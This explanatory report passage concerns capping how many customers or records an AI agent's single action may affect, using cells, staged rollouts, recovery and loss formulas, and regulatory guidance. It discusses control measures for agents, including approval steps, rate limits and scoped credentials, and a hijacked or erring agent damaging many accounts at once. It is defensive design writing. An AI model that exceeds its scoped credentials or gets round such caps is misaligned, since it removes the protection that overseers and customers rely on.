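Every divided service has parts that all its cells share. AWS describes the router as a single point of failure and recommends keeping it as simple as possible. Login, billing and settings are often shared too. Suppose a firm's 20 cells use one login system, and an agent tightens the password rules to fix one customer's complaint. If the change locks out everyone with an older password, it will affect customers in all 20 cells.

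Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites, has data centres in hundreds of cities. It released new software gradually, first to its own employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers. But Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that changes to settings reached the whole network within seconds. Two such changes caused outages in late 2025. On 18 November, a faulty automatic update to its bot detection system disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, a change to a security tool cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

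The November failure also disabled a tool that Cloudflare used on its own login page. Customers who were not already logged in and had no API token could not change their settings when they most needed to. Cloudflare promised to release configuration changes in stages, as it does with software, and its *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the work was complete.

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both released their code in stages, but not the data and settings that controlled it. A firm that uses agents could easily do the same, for example by testing a new version of an agent for weeks while letting anyone edit its instructions for all customers at once.

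An agent with credentials for every cell could also write a script that sends the fee command to each of the 20 databases in turn, changing a million accounts in a few seconds. Software outside the model should instead identify the customer who wrote in and issue a credential that works only for that customer's cell and that task. The agent may still work in every cell over a day, so the firm also needs a limit on its total changes across all cells. Credentials for creating, moving and deleting cells are even more dangerous, and a support agent doesn't need them.

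Each cell should have its own backups, under a credential that the agent never receives. If the same credential can reach both a cell's data and its backups, one mistake can delete both, as PocketOS at first believed had happened. And if the backups of all 20 cells are in one store, emptying that store would leave every customer without a backup.

Some tasks need data from many customers, which goes against the purpose of cells. For example, a thief might use one stolen card to make a small purchase on each of 20 accounts, each in a different cell. Nothing would look suspicious within any one cell, so only a program that sees all 20 purchases could find the pattern. The firm could copy the card numbers (in scrambled form), amounts and times to a central store that a fraud agent can read but not change. The agent then couldn't alter anyone's account directly, though it could still disclose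 the contents of the store. But if the cells automatically freeze every account the agent flags, one bad list could freeze a million accounts. Limiting how many flags each cell acts on would restore some of the protection.

Finally, the same fault can occur in every cell separately. If each cell has its own copy of an agent but all the copies run the same model, a misreading of the refund policy will affect customers in all 20 cells. Brooker gives the example of a computer that is out of action for one month a year, and so is available about 92% of the time. Adding a second such computer that can do the whole job raises availability to 99.3% if the two fail independently, but leaves it at 92% if they fail together. He considers new software one of the main causes of simultaneous failure, because a release can reach all the copies that engineers had kept apart. Updates to an agent's model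 or instructions should therefore go to one cell first.

### Division in agent systems

Replit used this kind of division to limit what agents can reach when it gave published apps their own production databases. A related approach separates the agent from the means of making changes. In *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026), coding agents can only propose changes in a fixed format. A separate program checks each proposal against rules for that type of task, writes the files itself, and records every step in an append-only log. The paper argues that this reduces how much a hijacked agent can damage, since the agent can't write to the project directly.

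That is plausible, but the paper's two trials don't test it. One produced a simple web page, and in the other, four models had completed 31 of 50 tasks on a medical dashboard. The checking program rejected nothing in either trial, so neither shows whether it would have stopped a harmful proposal. The rules also depend on the type of task, such as writing specifications or testing, not on which customers a change affects. A program in that position could still help with aggregation risk by applying an agent's bulk change to one cell, checking the result, and only then going on to the next.

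A firm can divide only the systems it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents under one organisation, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. In each successive setting, a single firm has less power over the available controls. If a travel firm's agent sends cancellations to an airline's agent, the travel firm can limit whose bookings its own agent may cancel, but it can't divide the airline's passengers into isolated groups.

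### The price of division

Cells cost money to build and run. According to AWS, they duplicate infrastructure, add complexity, and require a router and special tools for operating many cells. AWS adds that the number of servers need not grow much, since an application with 30 servers can sometimes spread the same 30 across its cells. Small cells are still likely to use their capacity less efficiently than large ones, and AWS doesn't recommend cells for every service.

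Staging delays changes. If each of four stages lasts a day, the last customers wait three days for a correction, and if it fixes a security flaw, attackers may exploit the flaw in the meantime. Cloudflare's change in December was an attempt to protect customers quickly from a newly discovered flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. For urgent fixes, short stages seem better than none, because even ten minutes would probably have been enough to reveal a crash like CrowdStrike's.

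Dividing a system costs money to set up, and the extra tools, spare capacity and slower changes are permanent. But division can still save far more than it costs, because losses recur for as long as an agent can reach every customer. Suppose a bulk mistake happens once in ten years and costs $20 for each customer affected. With one million customers in a single database, the average loss is $2m a year. If the customers are split equally among 20 cells and the mistake reaches only one, the average falls to $100,000 a year. If the cells cost $3m to build and $500,000 a year to run, they pay for themselves in a little over two years.

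On the same assumptions, a firm with 5,000 customers would save only $9,500 a year, which wouldn't pay for much engineering. It can still separate test data from live data and give its agent a credential for one customer at a time. Both cost much less than building cells.

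## How large a limit should be

A cap of ten customers per action may leave staff with hundreds of routine changes to approve, while a cap of 10,000 may allow a mistake that the firm can't afford. The firm can base the cap on the agent's normal workload, how quickly staff can repair a mistake, or how much money it can lose.

### One company, three numbers

Suppose a broadband company's agent makes 10,000 changes a month to customer records. Each customer has one record. Of these changes, 97% affect one record, 2.5% affect between 2 and 100, and 0.5% affect more than 100. These percentages are illustrative, since no firm seems to have published real ones. A member of staff has to approve any change above the cap, and each approval takes ten minutes.

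With a cap of one record, staff review 300 changes a month, which takes 50 hours. With a cap of 100, they review 50 changes in about 8 hours. The higher cap saves nearly 42 hours a month, or about $1,700 if a reviewer costs $40 an hour, but 250 changes that affect up to 100 customers each go through without review. If 1% of those changes are wrong, and each wrong one affects 20 customers, the agent will wrongly alter an average of 50 records a month. Reviewing the 250 changes would be worth the money if each wrong record cost the company more than about $33, or $67 if reviewers caught only half of the mistakes.

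The company can measure its workload by running the counting software for a month without letting it block anything. Somebody should then check the largest changes in the log, because a few may be mistakes.

Now suppose a wrong change can cut off a customer's internet connection, and staff can reconnect 200 customers a day. If the company decides that nobody should be without a connection for more than two days, its limit is 400 customers. That figure assumes that staff start work immediately. If they don't, the limit is

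customers restored per day × (tolerable days − days until someone notices)

If an error goes unnoticed for a day, the limit falls to 200. With a two-day delay, even one customer is too many, and the company needs to detect errors faster before a cap can help. The formula also assumes that each customer needs separate work. When one backup restores all customers at once, as at Railway, the number of customers has little effect on recovery time.

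The company could instead divide the amount it can afford to lose on one mistake by the worst plausible loss per customer. If it can afford to lose $30,000, and the worst plausible loss is $600 in refunds, compensation and lost business, the limit is 50 customers. Using the average loss would set the limit too high, because one command usually makes the same error for everyone it affects. With an average loss of $40, the limit would be 750 customers, and a $600 error affecting all of them would cost $450,000.

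| Basis for the limit | Customers per action | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 100 | How much harm a mistake does |
| Recovery | 400 | The cost of compensation |
| Tolerable loss | 50 | How long customers wait |

The recovery and loss figures are both upper limits, so the company should set the cap no higher than the lower one, which is 50. If 30 of the 250 medium-sized changes affect more than 50 customers, staff will have 80 changes to review each month, which takes 13 hours and 20 minutes, five hours more than with a cap of 100. If staff don't have the extra five hours, some bulk changes will have to wait, or the company can reduce the worst plausible loss, for example by removing the agent's permission to disconnect anyone.

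If the company instead had $3m to spend, the loss calculation would allow a cap of 5,000 customers, but recovery would still limit it to 400. A cap of 100 would probably remain the best choice, because raising it to 400 would save at most 8 hours of reviews a month, while a single mistake could affect four times as many customers.

The recovery figure is harder to apply to a running total. Staff who can reconnect 400 customers in two days couldn't keep up with nine separate mistakes in that time that each disconnect 50. But a budget of 400 changes every two days would stop the agent during ordinary work, since it makes nearly 650 single-record changes in that time. The company could count only changes that might interrupt somebody's service, so that correcting the spelling of a name wouldn't use up the budget.

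### Lower limits for some actions and some people

Some actions can't be undone. If the agent emails customers' call records to a stranger, staff can't restore their privacy. The restoration rate is zero, so the recovery formula gives a limit of zero. Taken literally, this would require a person to approve every email the agent sends. A more practical rule is to allow one recipient per call, with a small daily limit, and to require approval for any message that contains other customers' data.

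The loss calculation also supports a lower limit for irreversible actions, because irreversible errors usually cost more per person. If a wrong fee costs $20 to correct and a disclosure costs $5,000 in compensation, the same $30,000 covers 1,500 wrong fees but only six disclosures. With one cap for all actions, the company would have to limit the agent to six of any kind or accept a possible loss far above its limit. It can avoid this by setting a separate cap for each type of action.

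The same error can also harm some people much more than others. Two days without internet is a nuisance for most customers, but some depend on their connection for an alarm that calls an ambulance. A person should approve any change that could disconnect those customers, whatever the cap is for everyone else, because nobody should set a cap for them by dividing a budget by the cost of a death.

This requires the company to know which customers have alarms, and some will not have told it about theirs or will have acquired one since. The general cap should therefore be low enough to allow for a few of these unlisted customers in any group of 50. The list is also sensitive, and the agent doesn't need to read it, because the software that enforces the cap can check it and return only a refusal.

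### What agents actually do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best public evidence on how often agents take irreversible actions. The study sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's public API and used Claude, the company's own model, to classify each call in context. Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way.

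The 0.8% is a share of all calls in the sample, including those that only read data, such as checking the status of a system. At that rate, a firm that reviewed every irreversible action would review 80 out of 10,000 actions, which would take about 13 hours a month. But if only a fifth of the calls changed or disclosed anything, irreversible actions would make up 4% of those, and reviewing 400 out of 10,000 would take 67 hours.

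The figures for human involvement are probably too high. Anthropic checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but sometimes found one where there was none. Customers' systems may include later reviews that the researchers could not see. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data themselves, and they could not always distinguish real work from tests.

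The sample is also limited to one provider from late 2025 to early 2026, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. Tasks with many steps count more heavily than short ones because the sample consists of calls rather than tasks.

The study did not count how many records or people each call affected, which is its main gap for setting a cap. Its risk scores don't fill this gap because they are averages for groups of similar calls, so one disastrous bulk command would barely change them. The study's safeguards also don't have to limit the size of an action. An agent that asks before making payments would presumably count as having a safeguard, even if it could empty a customer table without asking.

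The study found that people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A cap enforced by software doesn't have this problem, because software can count rows as easily at the hundredth step as at the first.

### Payments, health records and cloud operations

The right limit also depends on what the agent is handling. For payments, a limit on the amount of money is more useful than a limit on the number of customers, since 100 refunds of $5 cost much less than one of $10,000. The loss calculation works well here because the harm is mostly financial. The money may not be recoverable, because the recipient may already have spent it.

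The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, describes how the data-privacy company Terminal 3 limits an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employees' records the agent can use and the most it can transfer in total. That maximum is total base salaries plus a margin. If salaries came to $800,000 and the margin were 5%, the agent could pay up to $840,000. It could not pay everyone twice, but the limit on the total alone would not stop it from overpaying one employee by $40,000.

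For legitimate bulk work, it works well to set a ceiling for each run based on what the task should need. The agent can then pay every employee, which a fixed cap of 50 people would prevent.

Health records need a cap on how many the agent can read as well as how many it can change. An agent that helps during a consultation could reasonably have access to one patient's record at a time. If a clinic wants to invite 3,000 patients for a vaccination, a person can approve the list and the agent can fill in a fixed letter. But a cap on the number of records protects only weakly against clinical errors. Deleting a penicillin allergy from a single record could kill the patient, so even a cap of one would be too high for that kind of change.

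In cloud operations, restarting a server may interrupt thousands of people for a minute, while deleting a storage volume may erase years of their data. A recovery limit can therefore be high for restarts and should be close to zero for deletions, unless the firm has a separate backup and has tested it.

Dayos, a software company described in IMDA's framework, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer decides. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments, security changes and permission changes.

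Sorting by type is sensible, but it also needs a limit on how many people one request can affect. Resetting one employee's password is a minor task. If the agent misread a request and reset the passwords of all 5,000 employees at a large firm, nobody could log in, yet the action would still be classed as a password reset. IMDA's account does not mention such a limit. The companies supplied the case studies themselves, so these are better evidence of how firms set limits than of how well the limits work.

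### Numbers in reporting law

Some legal duties already depend on how many people an incident affects. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital must report a breach affecting 500 or more people to the Department of Health and Human Services within 60 days of discovering it. For a smaller breach, it may wait until 60 days after the end of the calendar year, so the department might not hear about a January breach affecting 499 patients until the following March. The hospital must notify the patients themselves within 60 days in either case.

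Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, has no such threshold. A firm must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A breach that affects one person may be reportable if it exposes something serious. Where possible, the report must include the approximate number of people affected and the approximate number of records.

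These laws require reporting, and neither sets a number of victims that counts as safe. The 500-person threshold probably exists so that officials can deal with large breaches quickly without receiving a separate report for every misdirected letter. A hospital that capped its agent at 499 patients per action would have to file urgent reports less often, but 499 patients could still lose their privacy at once.

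The laws are more useful as a reason to count the people an agent affects. Without that count, a firm will struggle to complete a GDPR report in three days, and a US hospital won't know which reporting deadline applies.

### Guidance without numbers

None of the main guidance for agents appears to cap the number of customers or records that one action may affect. FINRA (2025), in its 2026 oversight report, suggests that brokers consider how to "limit or restrict agent behaviors, actions or decisions", but leaves the size of those limits to them. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, lists agents that execute trades among those that brokers are starting to explore, and adds that his observations create no new requirements. Existing duties still apply. FINRA's chief information officer told a conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's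 *How FINRA is using AI*. A trading agent would therefore need the automatic limits in rule 15c3-5, but each broker chooses those figures too.

IMDA comes closer to giving a number than most guidance does. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as payments above "a predefined amount". It also suggests an alert when an agent makes too many repeated calls within a specified time. The organisation has to set the amount and the time.

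Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee, override and stop high-risk AI systems, with measures that suit the risk and the system's autonomy. The one number in the article is a requirement that at least two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which applies to certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The article does not limit how many people an action may affect. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, leaves organisations to determine their own tolerance for risk.

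The security organisation OWASP (2025) lists cascading failures among ten risks for agent applications. The list helps a firm decide what to look for, but not how large a cap to set. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) matches agent controls, including a "Rate and Scope Limiter", to legal and ethical principles. This limiter is the right kind of control for aggregation risk, but its name doesn't indicate how strict it should be.

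AIUC-1, the certification standard that AIUC sells, involves more checking. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC tests an agent for failures such as unsafe tool calls and data leaks, and an independent audit follows. Resilient Cyber says one of the standard's controls covers agents that exceed their intended scope and take unauthorised actions. But the fee command was within the agent's scope, so an auditor would also have to ask how many fees the agent could change at once.

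A single limit would not suit every firm. A cap of 500 would be strict for a bank with ten million customers and have no effect on a dentist with 400 patients. Guidance could instead require each firm to write down its limit, how it was calculated, and who can change it. Microsoft reports that individual teams currently put their rules for agents in prompts, application code or other parts of the software, and that no standard mechanism exists. A firm with six agents could therefore easily have six different limits and nobody who knows all of them.

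### Caps that stop useful work, and caps that stop nothing

The usual objection to caps is that they defeat the purpose of automation, because if people have to check the agent's work, the firm might as well have them do it. Anthropic argues something similar when it advises governments not to require human approval of every action. It says such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from fewer approval rules, but its argument is reasonable for small, reversible actions.

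This objection has much less force against a cap on large changes. In the broadband example, a cap of 100 leaves 99.5% of changes fully automatic. Anthropic's alternative to approval is for people to monitor the agent and intervene when necessary, but a single bulk command leaves no time to intervene.

A cap can also allow more automation. In an engineering post, Anthropic argues that limiting the damage an agent can do may justify deploying a more capable one. As a contrasting example, the post cites Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose blast radius the company judged too large for release in April 2026. A firm might likewise give an agent access to its billing system only with a cap in place.

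The objection is strongest when bulk work is the agent's whole job. If 40% of 10,000 monthly actions affected more than 100 people, a cap of 100 would require 4,000 reviews, which would take 667 hours a month. Raising the cap until the reviews became manageable would remove most of the protection. A ceiling on each run, like the one Terminal 3 uses, or a release in stages would suit that agent better.

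Other critics have the opposite worry, that a firm will keep raising any fixed limit until it no longer stops anything. Incentives do favour this, because people complain whenever a cap delays a correct action, but nobody notices the disaster that a cap prevented. If a manager doubles a cap of 100 every three months to reduce complaints, it will reach 25,600 after two years, even though no single increase seemed reckless.

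Some evidence suggests that people relax controls as they get used to an agent. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. This doesn't prove that experienced users became careless, because they also interrupted the agent more often (in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users), and some may have changed a default setting they disliked.

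A high approval rate is also ambiguous. Users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. A similar rate at a firm could mean that the cap is too low, because nearly everything it held back was fine, or that reviewers have stopped reading the requests. IMDA recommends tracking how quickly reviewers respond as well as how often they refuse. If reviewers approve changes to 5,000 accounts in four seconds, the firm should fix the review before it considers raising the cap.

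The best way to keep a limit from drifting is to record it with the calculation that produced it. The broadband company's limit of 50 came from dividing the $30,000 it could afford to lose by a worst loss of $600 per customer. A manager who wants a limit of 100 would have to show that the company can now afford to lose $60,000, or that the worst loss per customer has fallen to $300. Complaints about delays would justify hiring another reviewer or redesigning the task, but not raising the limit. Temporary increases should expire automatically, and someone other than the person requesting them should approve them.

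The firm should also check that the cap still works. A cap that has blocked nothing for six months may be well chosen, or it may be too high or disconnected from the database. Sending an oversized command to a test copy of the system would show whether the software still blocks it. Comparing the cap with the agent's recent workload would show whether it is higher than the agent's normal work requires.
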